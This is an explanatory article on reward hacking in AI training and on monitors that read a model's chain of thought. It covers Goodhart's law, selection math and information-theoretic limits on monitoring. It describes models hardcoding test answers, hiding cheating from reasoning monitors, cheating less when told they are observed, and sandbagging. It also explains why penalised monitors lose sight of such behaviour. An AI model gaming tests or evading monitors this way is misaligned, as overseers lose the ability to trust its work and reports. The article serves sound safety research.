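# Why safety controls aimed at a specific failure can still miss it: the case of monitoring AI reasoning

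## Reward hacking, written reasoning and the monitors that read it

A targeted control is a safeguard designed to detect or suppress one specific failure. Spam filters and plagiarism checkers are familiar examples. AI developers use many such controls. Some scan the code a model writes for signs that the program cheats on its tests, and others check the model's written reasoning for plans to misbehave. Even a control aimed at the right failure can miss it, because the model adapts to the control rather than to its purpose.

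Much of the evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a task, the model makes several attempts, and a scoring program or a second model gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less probable. It does this over many tasks, using only the scores and not what the developer wanted. For helpfulness and tone, the score usually comes from a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. For programming, it can come from unit tests, which are short checks that run a program on a known input and compare the result with the expected output. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that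 test-based scores are narrow because they cover the final result and ignore the steps that led to it, although people often assume these scores are hard to game because a program computes them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detection methods, also applies the term to exploiting flaws in evaluations. Researchers use "specification gaming" and "reward gaming" to mean much the same thing.

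Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the digits of a number, and the model can see two tests: 12 should give 3, and 305 should give 8. The model submits this:

```
def digit_sum(n):
    if n == 12: return 3
    if n == 305: return 8
    return 0
```

The program passes both tests and earns full reward, but given 47 it returns 0 instead of the correct answer, 11. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built a training environment of this kind from a set of basic Python problems. The model sees two unit tests, and its reward depends only on those. The researchers hold back a third test to check whether the code solves the problem in general.

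Programmers call the trick hardcoding. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) counts code as hardcoded when its answers come from the test cases instead of from a computation, for instance through a lookup table. The definition excludes solutions that are merely wrong, incomplete or too slow, and code that treats small inputs separately as part of a real algorithm.

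The third test in the Python environment is a held-out check, meaning a test of behaviour that plays no part in training and that nobody has used to select the model. The second condition is easy to overlook. If a developer trains ten models and ships the one that does best on the third test, that test is no longer held out, even though no reward depended on it.

Held-out tests work fairly well against hardcoding. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests, and secretly kept back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code hardcoded answers in 2.1% of cases and OpenAI's Codex in 0.7%. On the nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the figures were three in nine and four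 in nine. None of the hardcoded programs for the 145 sound problems passed all the hidden tests. But a few honest programs also failed a hidden test, because they ran too slowly or overlooked an edge case, and three of Claude's shortcut solutions passed every test because the test set lacked the inputs that would have broken them.

### What the reasoning text adds

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Users first got models to write one by prompting them to think step by step, which improved their answers. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

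A model's written reasoning can reveal more than its answer because the reward in training usually depends on the final answer, and the reasoning counts only so far as it leads to a good one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, infer that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training punishes in the output, including an intention to misbehave. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the same argument in *An Alien Mind*, saying that if developers score only the outcome, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. The reasoning is also revealing because a model uses it as working memory on hard problems, writing down intermediate results and reading them back, so a plan that takes many steps will tend to leave a written trace.

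In the digit example, a reviewer can spot the special case by glancing at the code. In a real project, it might sit among hundreds of lines, next to a plausible comment, and the reviewer would have to work out what it is for. Sometimes the model's reasoning makes the purpose clear. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, across 24 test environments, monitors that read the reasoning did better in almost every setting than those that read only actions and final outputs.

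The written reasoning is still an incomplete record, because a model can do part of its computation without writing anything down. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring written reasoning, partly because newer models do more without it.

A reasoning monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. It receives the task and the reasoning, often together with the actions taken, and returns a verdict or a score. That score, the monitor readout, is distinct from the behaviour it tracks. Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the evidence available to it to predict what a model is doing. OpenAI stresses that this depends on both the monitor and the model, so it improves with a better monitor or with a model whose reasoning is easier to follow.

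### Three uses of a monitor

Developers can do three quite different things with a readout.

A monitor can simply observe, sending its readout to a log or a human reviewer while the model carries on. OpenAI runs a system like this on its own staff's coding agents, checking sessions after the fact. According to IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, the company said that in five months the system had covered tens of millions of agent sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal attacks on the system.

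Monitors can also block an agent's actions. Speed matters much more in this case, because the monitor has to return its verdict before the action takes effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes blocking actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. Alternatives to simply refusing an action include substituting a safer one, sending the case for closer review, or undoing what the agent did and having it try again, an option listed in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

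Or they can feed the readout into training as a penalty, so that the reward depends on both the task and the monitor's report. The table below shows the score for each possible attempt if passing the visible tests earns one point and a flag subtracts one. It assumes that the monitor never flags honest work and catches a hack only when the reasoning mentions it.

| Attempt | Task | Monitor | Total |
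|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution that works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest solution that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardcoded answers, reasoning mentions it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hardcoded answers, reasoning doesn't mention it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty lowers the score of the behaviour in the third row, as the developer hoped, but it doesn't affect the unmentioned hack in the fourth, which scores exactly as well as honest work. Whether honest work or the unmentioned hack becomes more common depends largely on how often each appears among the model's attempts. Honest solutions are common on easy tasks and may well become the model's usual behaviour there. On tasks the model can rarely solve, the unmentioned hack has the advantage. Anwar and colleagues deliberately created this harder case by keeping only the most difficult problems from a mathematics collection, counting any negative number as a correct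 answer, and adding a monitor's verdict to the reward. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning above hacked answers.

Selection pressure is any process that makes behaviours with better scores more common. A training penalty creates it directly. Observing and blocking don't change the model's weights, so they don't create it by themselves. They can still create it indirectly if, for example, staff read the logs and drop the candidate model with the most alerts, which favours models that trigger fewer alerts. Korbak and colleagues describe a slower version, in which developers use a monitor to find and patch exploitable flaws in their training tasks. Over several training runs, the hacks that survive may be the ones the monitor missed. They also note that a reward on the final answer alone can shape the reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both.

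Training can also put pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. The error had also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. Partly to avoid the effects of such pressure, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", other things equal.

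### Fewer alarms, or fewer hacks

If a monitor flags fewer failures after developers add a control aimed at them, the count alone doesn't show whether the failures became rarer or the monitor began to miss more of them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them hardcoded, and a monitor flags 80 of those 100. The developer adds a penalty and trains the model for a while, after which the monitor flags 4 in a new set of 1,000. The model may now hardcode 5 programs, with the monitor still catching four in five, or it may still hardcode 100, with the monitor catching one in 25.

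Hidden tests would separate the two cases, because they check what the programs do rather than what the model wrote about them. In the bad case, the model has learned obfuscated reasoning, meaning that its written reasoning no longer reveals its misbehaviour. The developer is then worse off than at the start, because there are as many hacks as before and the monitor no longer detects them. The low count of detected hacks also looks like success, so someone may relax another safeguard.

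### Adaptation and ordinary failure

Most controls that fail do so for reasons other than adaptation, and some fail because the detector is weak. Gabor and colleagues had several language models judge the same finished programs. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases of misbehaviour and GPT-4.1 missed none. Both models judged identical programs, so adaptation can't explain the difference, and the remedy is a better judge.

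Other controls look in the wrong place. *EvilGenie* included a detector for edits to the test files, but Claude Code and Codex never touched those files. Both hardcoded answers in their own solutions, which the edit detector alone would have missed. Sometimes a control isn't running at all, or covers less than people think. Redwood Research warns that failing to monitor even a small fraction of important traffic could leave a gap for a capable model to exploit. The Mythos error was an ordinary failure, a lapse in engineering process, but it may have led to reasoning that reveals less than it used to, which would be adaptation.

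*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts a reasoning monitor's misses into three kinds. The reasoning may omit the information, contain it in a form that is hard to follow, or state it clearly while the monitor still gets the answer wrong. A wrong verdict on clear reasoning suggests a weak monitor. Missing or illegible information suggests the problem lies in the model being monitored, but adaptation is only one possible cause. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can become obfuscated even without optimisation pressure on it. OpenAI lists other possible causes, including limits on reasoning length and random drift during training.

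Showing adaptation therefore requires training one copy of the model with the penalty and one without, then running the same monitor on both. Held-out checks establish which programs are really hacks. If the monitor misses far more hacks in the penalised copy, the penalty is the likely cause. If it misses as many in both, something other than the penalty is causing the misses. Few accounts from real deployments include such a comparison, so much of the evidence comes from controlled experiments.

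Adaptation also needs no intent, because nothing in the scoring table depends on a plan to deceive or on knowing that a monitor exists. Among many attempts, some hacks go unmentioned in the reasoning, perhaps because the model wrote less that time or described the special case as a "quick check". Those attempts keep their full reward, so the algorithm makes similar text more probable, and after enough rounds the model habitually leaves the hack out of its reasoning. Deliberate evasion is a separate possibility, and a more plausible one than it used to be. In a honeypot test described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured behaviour.

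## How selection separates a measure from its goal

Economists and social scientists described controls that stop working under pressure long before language models existed. They usually explain the problem using the idea of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. An exam mark is a proxy for learning, and a monitor readout is a proxy for honest behaviour. A proxy can track its goal closely while people only observe it, but much less closely once something starts selecting for good scores.

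### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. According to *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of him, he wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, which says that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target.

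Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and began setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money supply with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He also calls the law a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, so the original remark is weak evidence for the general principle it is now known as.

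The psychologist Donald Campbell drew a similar lesson from social statistics in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure people face to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. For a reasoning monitor, this would mean that the penalty makes the alert count less accurate and also changes how the model reasons.

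In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained that such relationships break down because they reflect how people made decisions under the old policy, and people decide differently under a new one. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the US gold depository, so its records show no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies. Removing the guards would still be a mistake, because they are the reason nobody tries. The Lucas critique also applies to a monitor's accuracy. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 hardcoded programs from a model that nobody has yet penalised for getting caught, it may not catch the same share once the model is penalised.

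Goodhart sees the Lucas critique as the core of his law, but adds that the people who set a target also change their behaviour, because they want to show that they have met it. They may, for example, overlook signs of manipulation. A developer who has told customers to expect fewer alerts has the same incentive.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. It sorts these effects by four mechanisms, which often occur together.

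Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so choosing the best proxy score also means choosing a lucky error. Suppose 20 candidate models each hardcode 5% of their programs, and a developer runs a perfect monitor on 200 programs from each. The average model gets ten flags, but the lowest of the 20 counts will typically be about five. If the developer ships that model believing it hardcodes 2.5% of its programs, they can expect to find 5% in the next batch.

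Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because when candidates really differ, the one with the best score is still better than average in expectation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards typical values, removes the predictable disappointment but won't necessarily lead to a better choice. Luck may explain part of Goodhart's original observation. The money measure with the steadiest record in 1970 had probably been somewhat lucky, so its record was likely to become somewhat less steady whether or not anyone targeted it.

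Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on reasoning a few hundred words long and finds that low suspicion scores reliably go with honest work. Training against the monitor moves the model towards the lowest scores it can get, and those may come from two-line reasoning that contains nothing to flag. The correlation the developer found held only for longer texts. Demski and Garrabrant find this mechanism especially worrying because the proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and then fail abruptly.

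In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy but the goal doesn't change with it, because something else produced the correlation between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a network that learns to predict human preferences may come to reward length, and training then produces longer answers of the same quality. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor by training the model to avoid the phrase "the tests only check" because it often appears in flagged reasoning. The phrase is a symptom of hardcoding, so removing it lowers the monitor's readout without reducing the hardcoding.

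Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The equivalent here would be a model that works out when a monitor is reading its reasoning and keeps signs of misbehaviour out of it at those times. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out in 2022 because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough. Leaving it out would be hard to justify now, because Claude Fable 5.2 cheats much less often if the prompt mentions that someone is measuring its behaviour.

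A model can adapt to a monitor without intending to evade it, but Demski and Garrabrant don't think there is a firm line between this and deliberate evasion. They think a search over a large and rich enough space is bound to include some candidates that follow adversarial strategies, so optimisation can create an adversary. They also suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger, starting with regressional, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial. If that's right, a developer who has dealt with lucky scores and misleading phrases has learned little about whether the model will try to evade the monitor. An adversary also has a reason to wait until testing is over.

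### Why large errors matter so much

These categories leave open how much selection a proxy can bear before it stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work this out for a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

G is the true goal, M is the measure, and ξ (xi) is the error, which is mostly assumed to be independent of G. Selection means keeping only the candidates whose M falls in the top fraction α. The question is whether M and G are still correlated among those candidates.

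In the weak form of Goodhart's law, that correlation is close to zero, so pushing M higher is useless. In the strong form, it is negative, so pushing M higher makes G worse.

Which of the two happens depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), very large ones almost never happen, and a candidate generally needs a good G as well as a lucky error to reach the top. The correlation still falls as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law, large ones are far more common, and a candidate can reach the top on error alone.

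The correlation between the measure and the goal can turn negative. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its goal value G, which ranges from 0 to 1, and an error that follows a power law El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots. Under this law, errors above any given level average about 1.67 times that level. If only candidates scoring at least 10 are selected, a worthless candidate (G = 0) needs an error of at least 10, so the worthless candidates selected have an average error and score of 16.7. A perfect candidate (G = 1) needs an error of only 9, so the perfect candidates selected have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16, which is lower than the worthless candidates' average. As selection gets stricter in this setting, the average G first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection.

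For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, never selecting more strictly than α = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between M and G before selection. The table compares this limit with their rough limit for normal errors, exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² = 1/ρ² − 1.

| Correlation before selection | Strictest selection, heavy-tailed errors | Strictest selection, normal errors |
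|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 49% | top 12% |
| 0.99 | top 14% | about 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | top 1% | no practical limit |

When errors are heavy-tailed, even a monitor whose readout has a correlation of 0.9 with honest behaviour supports little more than picking the better of two attempts. A correlation of 0.99 supports picking roughly the best of seven. Reinforcement learning repeatedly favours high scores, which makes it far more selective than picking the best of seven.

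The rule is only a rough guide. If the goal is heavy-tailed too, trouble can start at much stricter selection than the rule predicts. In one plotted case, it begins only when selection is stricter than about one in four million, while the stopping point under the rule is near one in 256. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, M becomes a better guide to G as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system, using what they acknowledge is a toy model. The system's designers choose among 100,000 versions using a measure that underestimates how easily users get hooked on what they have already seen. The measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best version has a true value of 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score has a true value of only 986. The simulation shows that a high overall correlation is very weak evidence about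 the true value of the top-scoring candidate.

### Errors that depend on the goal

A reasoning monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent of the goal, because its most serious mistakes happen when the model behaves badly, using hacks that its reasoning doesn't mention. The monitor's score also has an upper limit, while the harm it can miss may not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider this kind of case and prove that if the error has its thickest tail where the goal is worst, the average value of the goal can fall without limit as M rises.

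In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and study two cases. In the first, the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, and the kind of outcome is the same whether or not they are dependent. As long as the goal varies more than the error, G keeps rising with M, even as the correlation between them fades to zero and the measure becomes uninformative. They call this benign because the goal still improves.

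Their other case combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. G falls towards its minimum as M rises, which is how they define the strong form. Oddly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. The average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score a candidate must beat and a larger b means a lighter tail. Making m ten times larger cuts the average goal by a factor of 100 if b is 3, and by a factor of 10,000 if b is 5. This is one constructed example, and its exact formula won't carry over to real monitors. But it suggests that a monitor can be unsafe to optimise against even if its big mistakes are rare. Developers also need to know whether those mistakes coincide with the worst behaviour.

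*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from results like these that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore limit how far they optimise. The first claim seems right, because estimating the tail of ξ means measuring G in rare cases, and if G were easy to measure, nobody would need M. The paper also suggests that the strong form is plausibly the default, but this is more of a judgement, because the theorems cover only a few distributions, some of them benign.

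*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, there is always some proxy that improves on the status quo. The second result makes limited optimisation look worthwhile, but finding a suitable proxy is much harder than knowing that one exists.

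### An illustration with three behaviours

The tail results treat selection as a single cut, but training is gradual. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a control can look successful for a while and then fail.

Suppose a model makes three kinds of attempts at a set of programming tasks. Honest work makes up 79.9% of attempts and earns an average reward of 0.5, because half of the honest solutions pass the tests. Visible cheating, which the model mentions in its reasoning, makes up 20%. Hidden cheating, which it doesn't mention, makes up the remaining 0.1%. Both kinds of cheating always pass the tests, so without a monitor both would earn 1. The developer adds a monitor that flags all the visible cheating and none of the hidden cheating, and a penalty that cuts the reward for flagged attempts to 0.

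Training multiplies each share by exp(s × reward) and then rescales the three shares so that they add up to 100%. Here s is total selection, which grows with the number of training rounds and the strength of each.

| Total selection (s) | Honest work | Visible cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 96.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 84.2% | 0.1% | 15.6% |
| 13.4 | about 50% | almost 0 | about 50% |
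| 20 | 3.5% | almost 0 | 96.5% |

At s = 5 the control looks successful, and it mostly is. Flags have fallen by nine-tenths, and total cheating, visible and hidden, has fallen from 20.1% to 3.5% of programs. Total cheating reaches its minimum near s = 5.3, when hidden cheating overtakes visible cheating, and then rises. Near s = 10.6 it is back to its starting level, but the monitor now flags only about one program in a thousand. At s = 13.4 hidden cheating is as common as honest work. By s = 20 it makes up 96.5% of programs, and the monitor flags fewer than one in a million.

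The flags fall steadily throughout, but at s = 10 about one program in six would fail a held-out check for hardcoding.

Without the penalty, cheating makes up 75% of attempts at s = 5 and nearly 100% at s = 20. Almost all of it is visible. Hidden cheating never exceeds 0.5%, because visible cheating earns the same reward and starts out 200 times as common. The penalty therefore leads to much better behaviour for a long period, but by s = 20 it has barely reduced the amount of cheating and has made detectable cheating undetectable to the monitor.

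If the same calculation uses easier tasks, on which honest work also earns 1, honest work grows at the same rate as hidden cheating and remains 799 times as common however long training lasts. Visible cheating disappears and hidden cheating settles at about 0.125%, so the same monitor works as the developer intended despite its blind spot.

Real training follows this calculation closely enough for it to be useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same kind of equation to describe how common a behaviour becomes during reinforcement learning. Behaviours that earn more reward than the alternatives become more common, those that earn less become rarer, and those that earn about the same stay at their starting frequency. The corresponding equation for reward, with a learning constant fitted to a single run, predicted gains that correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318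 runs. The same constant, combined with measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) treats the equation more cautiously, as an idealised version of the updates that standard training makes. Its analysis still supports the main qualitative point, that higher-scoring options gain exponentially on lower-scoring ones.

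### Three conditions for failure

In this model, the control fails and hidden cheating takes over only if an undetected variant of cheating exists, that variant scores higher than honest work, and selection lasts long enough.

"Undetected" is a matter of degree. If the monitor caught hidden cheating 60% of the time, the average reward for it would be 0.4, which is less than honest work earns, so hidden cheating would become less common. The recall a monitor needs depends on how hard the task is. It has to catch a little over half of the cheating when honest work succeeds half the time, and more than 95% when honest work succeeds one time in twenty. It has to reach that rate on every variant the model can produce, because selection will favour whichever one it catches least often. There are also limits to how much a monitor can detect from the reasoning alone.

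The pay gap and the length of training combine in a simple way. Hidden cheating draws level with honest work when

s × (reward gap) = ln(honest share ÷ hidden share)

with the shares taken at the start. In the illustration the gap is 0.5 and the starting ratio is 799, which gives s = 13.4. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio, rarity offers less protection than one might expect. If hidden cheating started at one attempt in a million instead of one in a thousand, the crossover would move only to s = 27.2. Raising the average reward for honest work from 0.5 to 0.9 would move it to 66.8. In this model, then, a developer gains much more from making honest work pay than from making the hidden variant rarer at the start.

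If a monitor only observes or blocks, s stays at zero. Choosing between candidate models by alert count a few times raises s very little compared with a full training run.

### What the illustration leaves out

Selection may never reach some variants, because training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. In the formula, a behaviour with a share of one in a trillion grows like any other, but a training run that samples ten million attempts will almost certainly never produce it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar ceiling on reward, set by what the model can already achieve at least once in several attempts. The protection that rarity gives can weaken during training, since reinforcing one behaviour may make a related one more likely.

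Hiding can also make cheating fail more often, because a model may need to write out its plan to cheat on a hard task. If hidden cheating passed the tests only 40% of the time, it would earn less than honest work in the illustration and would die out. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which Goodhart co-wrote decades after his original remark, studies a prediction model that is built from clean data but whose inputs people can later manipulate at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the manipulation, the bias in the predictions is proportional to the sum of the squared weights on the inputs. Relying heavily on one input is therefore especially risky when that input is easy to change, as wording often is for a language model.

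The illustration keeps the rewards fixed, but a model in training usually gets better at the task. Suppose the reward for honest work rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 between s = 0 and s = 20. Hidden cheating then rises to about 16% of attempts and stays there, because by that point it earns the same reward as honest work. A partial failure like this might be harder to notice than a complete one, and it would persist however long training continued.

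The largest simplification is treating the three behaviours as separate. In a real model they share the same weights, so a penalty for visible cheating can affect hidden cheating directly. The penalty might make the model less inclined to cheat at all, and the illustration would then be too pessimistic. It might instead teach the model to leave evidence of cheating out of its reasoning, and hidden cheating would then grow faster than the formula predicts. The mathematics does not determine which of these happens.

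## What a monitor can learn from written reasoning

Even a perfect monitor can find only what the reasoning contains, and a real monitor may miss some of it. Anwar and colleagues separate these two limits using information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another.

### Prompt, reasoning, output and property

Their framework has four variables: the prompt X, the written reasoning Z, the output O, and the property Y that the monitor looks for. In the digit-sum task, X is the request with its two visible tests, Z is what the model writes before coding, O is the program, and Y is whether the program is hardcoded. The model writes Z after reading X, then writes O using both. Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so two identical programs for the same task are equally hardcoded, whatever reasoning came before them.

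Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. For monitoring, the important quantity is I(Y;Z|X), the information the reasoning gives about the property to someone who has already read the prompt. This measure accounts for the prompt because the prompt can be a strong clue by itself. If a model cheats on nearly all very hard tasks and on no easy ones, a monitor could do well by judging the difficulty without reading the reasoning.

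### How much accuracy the reasoning can add

Anwar and colleagues compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that also sees the reasoning. Both know exactly how likely the model is to produce each possible output, and both judge outputs perfectly. The difference in their accuracy is δ (delta), and it obeys

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

where the information is in nats, a unit in which one bit is about 0.69.

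The gain can't be negative, because an ideal monitor can ignore reasoning that doesn't help. It also has an upper limit. Reasoning improves a guess only as far as it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, and by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the mutual information limits the average size of that shift. So if the reasoning carries no information about Y, the gain is zero.

To see how the bound behaves, suppose half of a model's programs are hardcoded, the prompt gives no clue which ones, and the reasoning behind honest programs never mentions hardcoding. The table shows how well an ideal monitor performs as the model mentions its hardcoding less often.

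| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | Information about hacking | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain (δ) | Upper bound on δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.61 bits | 90% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.24 bits | 70% | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 0.025 bits | 52.5% | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0 bits | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The bound doesn't predict the gain well, overstating it by a factor of two to eight in the first three rows. For a yes-or-no property, the gain can't exceed 0.5, because always guessing the more common answer is right at least half the time. The bound is tighter than this limit only when the information is below about 0.18 bits. It is mainly useful for showing that a monitor can gain very little from reasoning that carries almost no information about the property.

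A related result gives the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no property that holds half the time, an ideal monitor needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes nearly as much extra information as going from 70% to 90%. Written reasoning may therefore carry enough information for a useful monitor but far too little for one that has to work without other safeguards.

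Accuracy can also understate how useful a monitor is when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are hardcoded, and a suspicious phrase appears in the reasoning for 100 programs, 40 of which are hardcoded. The best guess for any program is "honest" whether or not the phrase appears, so δ is zero. But a developer who reviews only the programs with the phrase will find 40% of the hardcoded programs by checking 10% of all the programs.

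This analysis describes a model at one moment. Training changes what the model writes, and δ changes with it. The theorem sets one ceiling before training and another after, but it can't be used to predict whether the ceiling will rise or fall.

### Predicting the program but not the cheat

Reasoning can reveal a lot about the output without revealing anything about the property the monitor is checking for. Suppose the model is equally likely to write any of four programs for the digit-sum task. Two treat the number as text and two use arithmetic, and each pair contains one general program and one hardcoded one. The model writes, "I'll convert the number to text first." This rules out half the programs, so it gives one bit of information about the output. But one of the two remaining programs is hardcoded, so the monitor still has only a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether the model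 will hardcode.

Anwar and colleagues express this as an equation:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

The information that reasoning contains about an output is the sum of its information about the property being monitored and its information about the rest of the output. In the example, the whole bit is about the rest of the output. Reasoning must therefore be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that isn't sufficient.

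An ideal monitor could determine whether a program was hardcoded if the reasoning contained all of its code. Properties that show up in a plan are easier to monitor than properties that depend on details the model settles only when it writes the output. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning describes a correct recursive algorithm, but the program could still crash with a stack overflow because of a later coding choice, for example if it copies a large matrix every time a function runs.

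The framework also implies that an ideal monitor does at least as well reading the program as reading the reasoning, because the program and the prompt together determine Y. Real monitors often do better with the reasoning. The reasoning may contain less information in the strict sense but more information that a monitor of limited ability can extract.

Some misbehaviour doesn't fit the framework because it depends on why the model produced an output. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test can give the same wrong answer as a model that made an honest mistake. Reasoning that predicts the answer perfectly might not show which happened. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold when a monitor looks for properties of the model or its thinking, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

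### Information gap and elicitation error

A real monitor can fall short of the ideal one in two ways. It has an information gap if it misreads the reasoning and so predicts a different output from what the model tends to write. It has elicitation error if it would misjudge the output even after predicting it correctly.

Suppose the model writes, "Handle the known inputs first." One monitor interprets this as a plan to make the program faster and predicts that a general solution will follow. This failure is an information gap. Another monitor correctly predicts a line that returns 3 for the input 12, but makes an elicitation error by labeling the line acceptable because the program passes its tests.

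Anwar and colleagues prove that the accuracy a monitor loses, compared with the ideal, is at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

Each error measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two match exactly. The errors add together, so a developer who removes one still has to deal with the other.

To reduce the information gap, a developer can train the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and the outputs that followed. In theory, a copy of the model used as the monitor has no information gap, because its predictions match what the model tends to write. This fits Stickland and Korbak's finding that a model trained to hide information in its reasoning is its own best monitor. However, the theorem assumes that the copy's verdict uses everything it could predict, and a model that simply answers a question about the reasoning may not do that.

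Elicitation error can be reduced with a more capable monitor, more computation per verdict, or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues rewrote the prompt for one monitor, a Llama model, and its false-positive rate on the same saved mathematics answers fell from 53.1% to 13.4%. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because language models are still poor at hiding meaning in innocent-looking text. This expectation is based on research from 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

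### Reasoning learned for one task and used for another

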